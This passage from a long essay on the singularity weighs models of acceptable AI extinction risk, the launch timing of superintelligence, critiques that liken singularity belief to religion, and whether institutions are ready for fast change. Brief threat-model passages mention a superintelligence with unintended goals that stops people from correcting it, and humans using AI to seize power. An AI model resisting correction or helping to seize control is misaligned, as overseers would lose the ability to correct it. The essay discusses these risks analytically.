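where *u*(50) is the utility of being 50 times as rich. With the logarithmic form, *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, being 50 times as rich is worth 9.91 units, and the limit is about 39 per cent. With the form 7 − 1/*c*, which corresponds to *γ* = 2, it is worth 6.98 units, and the limit is about 14 per cent. Making people a million times as rich would hardly change that, because they already have 6 of the 7 units that consumption can ever give them.

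Jones's figure for infinite consumption with *γ* = 2 is 7.1 per cent, half the limit in this example. It is lower because people in his model would keep getting richer without AI, so they have more to lose.

Poorer people have less to lose. Someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, about $10,000 a year, has 7 − 4 = 3 units of utility. Becoming 50 times as rich would raise that to 6.92, so this person should accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. The two people should accept different levels of risk, although they have the same forecasts and the same utility function.

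Longer life changes the answer more than wealth does because it adds years that are each worth as much as the old ones. Doubling a lifespan turns 6 units into 12, which justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent even if nobody gets richer. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. His table gives limits of only about 27 to 30 per cent for a halved death rate when *γ* is 2 or 3, because he counts later years for less.

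For people who are already well off, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on medicine. An AI that made everyone rich within a decade but left lifespans unchanged would justify a risk of only a few per cent.

### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if ten billion people could live around each of the 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

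Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though that argument seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing 1 per cent of the future, or ten million years if that future lasts a billion. Even a slight gain in safety therefore outweighs any delay people could realistically cause.

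The argument assumes that people could settle other stars, that the lives there would be worth living, and that creating a happy life is as good as adding the same well-being to an existing one. It also assumes that well-being in distant centuries matters about as much as well-being in this one. Bostrom shows that weaker versions of these assumptions lead to the same conclusion, but someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist can reject that conclusion.

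Jones's results seem to contradict Bostrom's. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. Part of that rise comes from faster population growth, since he keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In a variant that fixes the number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

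The conflict arises mainly because Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas Bostrom compares settling the stars sooner with settling them later. If people could have the longer lives a few decades later at lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay. Jones acknowledges leaving out this option.

### When only people now alive count

Those decades matter a great deal to people who would die during them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves out future generations and considers what would be best for people now alive. Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so people now alive wouldn't be safe without superintelligence either.

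He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *p*, the risk of extinction, is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

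The 97 per cent figure assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Few people value their lives in that way, so the figure is not a guide to how much risk they should accept. Bostrom himself says that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Someone who considers 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50 per cent.

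His later models allow people to wait while research makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. Another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes in that year, and a successful launch would have saved most of them.

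The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the same 50 per cent risk fell by only 1 per cent of its level each year, the best policy would be to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. But if people also valued each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best policy would be to wait 29 years.

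The level of risk worth accepting also depends on age. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk again falls by a tenth each year, someone who can expect ten more years of life should want to launch once the risk is down to 48 per cent, while someone who can expect sixty should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. Grandparents and grandchildren who agree on every forecast could therefore want launch dates more than a decade apart, unless they put each other's interests first.

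Bostrom sums up his policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would build a capable system quickly and then take their time launching it. He expects the best time for a pause to be just after the system is capable enough to launch, because researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it. He thinks the first months of that work would reduce the risk fastest.

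The 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seems. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people must weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. In the new paper, he doesn't claim that only existing people matter, and he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

Unlike a heart patient choosing whether to have an operation, a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including healthy people who would have refused. Olle Häggström (2025) makes this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, using the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none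 of the people they put at risk.

The usual reply is that if every person had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affects millions. Häggström accepts this and asks for democratic consent instead. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he proposes that developers be required to get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Supporters of rapid development can also answer that a ban would condemn some dying people who would gladly have taken the risk, and that nobody has asked them either. That is true, so no policy has everyone's consent. But that doesn't mean a few companies may choose for everyone, especially as their leaders may have unusual preferences. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity.

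Häggström also thinks Bostrom's calculations leave out most of what people want, such as a future for their grandchildren and for humanity. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and described his approach as one component of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means nobody should use the 97 per cent figure to justify a launch.

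### Deciding without reliable probabilities

A limit of 7 or 30 per cent can be useful even if nobody knows the actual risk, because a rough range is sometimes enough to tell whether the risk exceeds the limit. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is well above the limit in Jones's model if AI only increases wealth and *γ* is 2 or 3. If AI also halved the death rate, a 10 per cent risk would be acceptable, but Irving's 50 per cent would still be far too high.

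Deciding whether to spend money on reducing AI risk requires even less precision. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The right amount still depends on whether the spending reduces the risk.

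A limit on acceptable risk can also mislead people who apply it to each product separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against allowing that much risk for each new model. If the risks were independent, 35 releases at 2 per cent each would leave humanity with less than an even chance of survival.

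Not knowing how dangerous a technology is gives people a reason to adopt it more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that nobody can scale back once it has spread. Adopting it slowly lets people stop if they learn that it is harmful. But waiting indefinitely is not the best choice in their model, because it delays the benefits and because people learn about some dangers only by using the technology.

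### What if waiting is cheap?

A threshold for acceptable risk is the wrong basis for deciding whether to go ahead now if a short delay would remove most of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule several months late. Because its computing power keeps growing, development then takes a smaller share of it, and the laboratory can use the rest for more safety research. After a year's delay, for instance, development would need an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

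In this scenario the risk falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. Even people who care only about those now alive should welcome that trade-off. By Bostrom's figures, a year's wait results in the deaths of about 2.5 per cent of them, while the risk to all of them falls by 67 percentage points.

Safety research may, however, work much less well than Gan's scenario assumes. He based the scenario on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep the risk below his monthly ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

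Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or could become permanent. If a rival used the delay to take the lead, the pause might raise the risk. Gan allows for this only by limiting the delay to a year, and Bostrom's formulas for the best launch date leave it out.

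## The comparison with religion

The possible outcomes of the singularity include human extinction and lives of 1,400 years. People once encountered such high stakes mainly in sermons, and many critics conclude that the singularity is an old religious story in technical language. In that story, the present world is about to end, a better one will replace it, the saved will escape death, and a small group knows roughly when this will happen.

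The best-known version of the charge began as a joke in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. A character in it calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which Christ will carry living believers up to heaven. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls MacLeod's phrase dismissive and ironic. In the novel, though, the nerds were right, and some of them became superhuman minds.

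### The story and its forerunners

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds three features in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He sees all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men complain that human beings learn slowly, forget and die. They look forward to a virtual world of intelligent machines, which people will enter by copying their minds into software. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci adds that these writers replace God with evolution as the force that guarantees the outcome.

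Even the resurrection of the dead has a counterpart, which the science journalist Adam Becker describes in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of letters, bills and music that belonged to his father, who died in 1970. He hopes an AI will combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him, and produce a program that talks like his father.

Some forerunners had openly religious aims. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, believed that science would physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. His ideas fed into cosmism, a Russian movement that saw space travel as a path to immortality. In *Dear Google, please solve death* (2017), the British philosopher John Gray quotes the slogan of a 1920 manifesto, "Dead of the world, unite!" After Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet trade minister, Leonid Krasin, tried to freeze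 his body with a German refrigerator so that scientists could revive it later, but condensation made it decay faster. In *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, Gray describes the singularity as a recycled apocalypse and mind uploading as "a high-tech Rapture".

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who studied fossils, thought that evolution was drawing human minds together into a layer of thought around the Earth. He believed the process would end in an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Fisher and Severini mention strong resemblances between his ideas and the singularity movement's, and a possible direct historical link.

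The comparison fits some versions of the singularity much better than others. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". But Good did not promise eternal life, and Chalmers's premises could all be true even if people still died at eighty. The Collisons' claim that people are founding companies faster has no religious counterpart.

### What the likeness can prove

Critics use the comparison with religion to argue that the singularity won't happen, that people believe in it for bad reasons, and that the belief does harm.

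The singularity's resemblance to religious ideas is not evidence that it won't happen. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a cosmist who hoped that people would leave the Earth and become bodiless and immortal, also correctly derived the equation that relates a rocket's speed to the fuel it burns. Cosmists wanted both spaceflight and resurrection for the same religious reasons, but engineers have achieved only spaceflight. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the origins of the two hopes.

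Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in most apocalyptic stories (a corrupt present, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia) and matches each one to warnings about AI. Thelot argues that the similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But the same six stages fit real dangers. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to change its orbit. A government deciding whether to worry about an asteroid has to calculate its path, because a warning's resemblance to an apocalyptic story doesn't show whether the asteroid will hit.

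The long record of failed prophecies is a better argument. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and every date that has passed was wrong, so anyone who announces the end of the world deserves some initial doubt. But such a list can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Most of its entries also rest on scripture or revelation, whereas people can test at least parts of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good's and Yudkowsky's failed dates are a fairer comparison, and they are mainly evidence against predicting precise dates.

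To show that people believe for bad reasons, a critic needs evidence about how they form and revise their beliefs. Becker reports that, by Kurzweil's own account, his father's death first led him to explore what technology might make possible. Kurzweil says in *The Singularity Is Near* that he began studying trends to time his inventions and wasn't looking for a substitute for religion. Both accounts may be true, and neither affects whether his curves are right.

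Hope probably distorts Kurzweil's judgement about how long people will live. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. It couldn't, but in 2024 he told an audience in Texas that some of them would "absolutely" live for five hundred years. In 2010 he graded his own forecasts and found 86 per cent of them accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

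That doesn't show that others share the fault. Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and later decided that it would probably kill everyone, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. A critic could answer that prophecies of doom are religious too, but if hope and fear both count as signs of religion, no change of mind could count against the charge.

The claim that the belief is harmful requires evidence that people act on it and that the results are worse than they would otherwise have been. Geraci has some evidence that people act on it. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology law that passed in 2003, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on the field. A congressional committee also discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. But more money for nanotechnology isn't obviously harmful. Geraci lists critics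 who fear that believers will neglect their bodies and present problems, but he leaves open whether believers do.

His comparison with Japan suggests that religious background can affect how people see the same machines. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The engineer Minoru Asada says that Japanese people tend to think of a machine as a friend or partner. None of this involves escaping the body or the present world.

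Becker gives a more worrying example in the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that the world would miss its climate targets anyway, so it should use more energy to reach AGI, which would solve the problem. Becker replies that most of the necessary technology already exists and that the obstacle is political. If governments gave up on climate policy because they expected AI to solve the problem, the belief would do great harm. To prove that it already has, we would need to find a government that gave up on climate policy and wouldn't have done so without the belief. Companies would build data centres for profit even if none of their leaders believed in a singularity.

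Gray and Thelot add that salvation by technology would probably go to those who could pay for it. Gray thinks that a society where the rich lived several times as long as everyone else would be unstable, and that people who dream of technological immortality forget how easily institutions collapse. This objection to their plans is reasonable whether or not the plans have religious roots.

### Do forecasters expect to be saved in time?

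One charge of wishful thinking can be tested against forecasters' ages. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she compared the predicted dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, and they matched in every case.

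Maes didn't keep the data, but in 2007 Kevin Kelly published his own collection of singularity forecasts in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. His Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. In half of the cases Kelly collected, the forecaster would see the singularity if they lived to 100.

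That is weak support. If forecasters aged 40 all lived to 100 and picked dates at random from the next 120 years, half of those dates would fall within their lifetimes.

A more distinctive claim is that forecasters choose dates close to the end of their lives. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, and for 55 of those they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death in either direction. If the gaps between predicted date and death were spread evenly over fifty years, a ten-year window would contain 20 per cent of them, so there is little sign of clustering.

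AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test that used a later version of the same data. If all forecasters expected AI at the end of their own lives, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, so age explained about 0.03 per cent of the variation.

Both tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't directly save anyone from death. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for forecasts of mind uploading or the singularity, where the forecaster has more at stake. A few famous cases can't settle this. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030, the last year of his forecast. But Chalmers, who thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, would turn 134 that year.

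Forecasters do seem to favour one range of dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column when comparing experts with non-experts, a comparison they did not use in their test of lifespans. Armstrong then redid the analysis with new categories. Across all groups, 36 per cent of forecasts put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, and among researchers working on AGI the figure was 54 per cent. Researchers may favour such dates because they make the work seem important but are too distant to embarrass them during their current careers. That would be a professional bias, not a religious one. But people who honestly thought the technology was fairly close would choose similar dates.

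### Does talk of inevitability hide choices?

Prophets often present the future as already fixed, and critics hear the same certainty in talk about AI. Kurzweil has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and in 2021 Altman called the coming future "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot justify such certainty. They say people must also be sure that machines can be intelligent, that history will continue along its past course and that exponential growth will last, which takes "a sort of faith in technology".

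Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, complained that books about the singularity are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. His main objection concerns human agency. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argues that technology doesn't create itself, and that a society that plays down individual agency in effect denies people dignity and control over their lives. When a company replaces its call-centre staff with software, for example, it is misleading to say that AI took the jobs, because managers chose to make the change.

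Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that expect AGI to arrive whatever they do will race to build it first. As an illustration with invented values, suppose two developers each value mutual restraint at 4, building alone at 3, a race at 2, and holding back while the other builds at 0. If a developer thinks its rival will build with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) and building is worth 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is below one third. If each developer is convinced that the other will build, they race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

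If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each developer does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do. Changing the developers' beliefs would then make no difference, and only changing the rewards or making an enforceable agreement could prevent the race. Fisher and Severini are right that claims of inevitability can push developers to build, but dropping those claims might not be enough to stop them.

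Many people who take the singularity seriously don't think it is inevitable. Chalmers says people might choose not to build the machines. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, which would be pointless if nothing could prevent it.

### Who gains from saying it?

Most of the well-known people who declared in 2026 that the singularity was close or had begun run AI companies or helped to found them. Investors will pay more for a company that seems about to change history. Becker told Hendrix that technology billionaires have "almost a religious faith" in ideas that make their interests seem to match humanity's, and that these ideas give them "moral absolution". This plausibly explains why the singularity appeals to them. But he also said that no science supported their claims about AI, which is hard to defend now that AI systems prove open conjectures in mathematics.

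Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, accuses the pessimists instead. In a 2023 essay that Fisher and Severini quote, he called them either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". By the second group he meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. He and Becker could both be right, since a company might use promises to impress investors and warnings to get rules that suit it.

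A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an executive would announce the singularity if it had begun, and a 60 per cent chance if it hadn't. The announcement then raises the odds that it has begun by a factor of only 1.5. If the chances were 50 and 5 per cent for someone with nothing to gain, the same announcement from that person would raise the odds tenfold.

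Some of the warnings come from people who gave something up, which a wish to sell AI can't explain. Hinton left Google in 2023 because of his fears about AI, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Tsimerman abandoned a distinguished career in mathematics. They may still be biased in other ways, and people who issue warnings can enjoy the attention. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". If so, his mood is a reason to give his estimate less weight, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments for the danger are sound.

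## The argument that humanity is not ready

*Readiness* is the ability of people and institutions to notice, understand and respond to a change before its harm becomes irreversible. A claim that humanity isn't ready is hard to check unless the speaker says who has to be ready, for what, and by when.

| Who | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Software that does their job | Before their savings run out |
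| A firm | Rivals that offer the same service with a tenth of the staff | Before its customers leave |
| A state | A small group that uses AI to seize power | Before the group controls the army and the police |
| The species | A superintelligence with goals nobody intended | Before it can stop people from correcting it |

A country may be ready for one of these and not for another. Good unemployment insurance, for example, offers no protection against a coup.

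A wealthy country can still be unprepared. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which assessed countries' preparedness for epidemics, and then lost more than a million people to Covid. People who approve of a technology may also be unprepared for it. Someone who happily uses AI all day may have no plan for losing a job to it, while a trade union that detests AI may have negotiated generous redundancy pay. Readiness is also different from machine safety. A perfectly obedient AI could help its owner seize power, and a hospital that can go back to paper records can keep working when its software fails.

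### How the idea developed

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the theory of *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that technology usually changes first, and that the laws and customs that adjust people to it follow after a delay. His main example was industrial accidents, which killed about 25,000 American workers in 1913. An injured worker who wanted compensation usually had to sue. Germany had introduced automatic compensation in 1884, but most American states passed such laws only in the 1910s.

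Ogburn found some causes unrelated to a shortage of ideas. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the law were only one group among the voters whose representatives had to pass it. He also saw a problem with his theory. Whenever someone thinks of a better law, the existing one starts to look late, so a lag can appear even though nothing has got worse. Technology also doesn't always change first. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* notes that Ogburn cited India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove changes in the rest of the culture.

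While Ogburn compared one part of society with another, the American writer Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), compared the pace of change with the pace at which individuals can respond. He had coined the term "future shock" in 1965 for the distress people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". It resembles the culture shock of a traveller abroad, except that the sufferer cannot return to a familiar society. Toffler's main addition was the idea that the speed of change has its own effects on people, whatever the direction of the change. A person might welcome a new job, a new city and a new baby, yet be unable to cope with all three in one month. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) quotes his thesis that there are "discoverable limits" to the amount of change a human being can absorb.

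The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 planners could have designed cities that didn't need cars, but nobody had seen what millions of cars would do to a city. By 1970 the effects were clear, but many people lived in suburbs they could leave only by car. Faster change makes this dilemma worse, because people may come to depend on a technology before anyone has finished studying it.

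In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu blamed human nature, arguing that moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. These feelings work badly when billions of people each add a little to climate change, or when a few could kill millions with an engineered germ. Ogburn had already asked whether culture was changing faster than human biology, according to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of his book. Persson and Savulescu went further and wanted scientists to look for biological ways to make people more moral.

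If they are right, slower technology would not be enough, because they think the problem is what people care about, not how fast people think. But people with the same biology abolished legal slavery, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. So institutions can evidently make up for some of what moral feelings lack.

Amodei, who heads an AI company, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that it is deeply unclear whether human society and its systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power AI will bring. He gives two reasons for doubt. First, when machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, where the work was fairly similar, but AI could affect finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a junior analyst who lost one job could not easily move to another. Second, AI could earn trillions of dollars a year,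 so governments and companies find it hard to accept even mild restraints, however clearly they see the danger.

Amodei still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. He also says that nobody can stop or even substantially slow the technology, a conclusion that serves the interests of his company, which develops AI.

Reviewers disagreed about how helpful the essay is. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* complained that essays like Amodei's list areas of society that need "reimagining" without examining what that would require. The complaint is partly fair on jobs, where Amodei proposes better data and higher taxes but regards them as temporary measures until AI can help people redesign markets.

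### The argument in four premises

The case that humanity is not ready for the singularity runs:

1. Technological change will speed up greatly.
2. Human judgement and institutions will speed up much less.
3. People must meet some challenges before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. Help from AI will not arrive in time for all of these.

If the premises are true, people will miss some of the deadlines unless they prepare in advance.

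How much less is "much less"? Suppose people need *L* years to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out, and the harm becomes irreversible *T* years after the first signs. They are ready if *L* is less than *T*. If technology then moves *s* times as fast and people respond *a* times as fast, they are ready only if

*s*/*a* < *T*/*L*

If a country needs five years to respond to a problem and has twenty, *T*/*L* is 4, and technology could move almost four times as fast before the country's institutions had to improve. If technology moved ten times as fast, the country would have only two years and would have to respond more than 2.5 times as fast as before. A lag alone therefore does not show that people are unready. The first problems to cause trouble would be those that already left little time to spare.

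The third premise covers fewer problems than it might seem to. Collingridge's dilemma is about changes that are hard to undo, but most of them can still be undone. A government that compensates dismissed workers five years late has harmed them, but it can still help them. Human extinction would be irreversible, and a dictatorship guarded by machines that never rebel might be too.

### A century in a decade

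In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse give a detailed version of the argument. They expect that AI capable of doing research will bring a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above one half and think it could easily start in the next ten years.

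They support the first premise by arguing that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do multiplies. By their figures, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms make training roughly three times as efficient each year, and improvements after training add about another factor of three.

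AI's contribution to research is easy to overlook while it is small, and someone who judged by its early effect would expect little to happen. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. The total is 114 units after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three.

Ten times the research effort may not bring ten times the progress, because experiments can still slow the work. But the argument that humanity is not ready doesn't depend on a century of progress in a decade. If AI sped up only hacking, or only the design of dangerous germs, people could still fail to prepare in time for that threat.

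MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A Soviet submarine captain wrongly believes that war has begun, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

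Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". The history supports him, since many of the president's advisers at first wanted an air strike and settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people are hard to speed up. In a second thought experiment, the century's technology arrives at its usual pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

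MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect research that needs slow or expensive experiments to fall behind research done by computer. This gap could be dangerous if, for example, AI made it easy to design a new germ while a vaccine against it still had to go through trials.

Institutions also keep to fixed timetables. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been a cause. This is good evidence for the second premise, but notice also gives outsiders time to read the data and object. A regulator that dropped it would act sooner and probably make more mistakes.

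### What people can't leave to later AI

One reply is that people need to solve only alignment, because a superintelligence with the right goals can deal with everything else, and other preparations will be useless if its goals are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to AI. For example, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today may add little if AI can soon do the same work far faster. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough for AI to help people manage it.

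They think other problems will come too early for superintelligence to solve. People who already run a government or an AI company could use AI well below superintelligence to take complete control of a country. That would be easier than a takeover by AI alone, so it could happen sooner. Nobody could count on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. Of all their examples, this one supports the fourth premise best.

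Some preparations take years, no matter how good the advice is. Governments have to negotiate treaties, and the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office long before. Early rules can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, and the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could also last.

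Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. If the value of resources rises with their square root, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing now to share, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to agree.

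In this example, the winner might break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible. An early agreement would help only if something could still hold the winner to it afterwards.

Good advice also doesn't help officials who can't get it or won't follow it. In early 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Politicians often choose human advisers for loyalty, and might choose AI advisers that flatter them.

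### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that society faces such sudden change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into products and people change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

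Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because nobody could let them learn by crashing.

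If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, *s* can't exceed *a* by much, because technology affects people only as fast as they adapt to it. This is a good reply where harm depends on wide use. A bank, for example, has to reorganise its work before it can replace most of its clerks, so the clerks and the government get some warning.

The reply is much weaker where a few users can do the harm. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't have to wait for the company to adopt AI. Slow adoption would even help the criminal, since defenders who must follow procedures would get the new tools later. A small group could cause many of the harms that fit the third premise, such as a pandemic or a coup.

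Amodei answers that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". He expects start-ups with far fewer employees to take customers from established firms that are slow to use AI. So far the evidence from firms fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Estrada (2026), in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*, cites a McKinsey survey in which only about 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings, mostly by a small amount.

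Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

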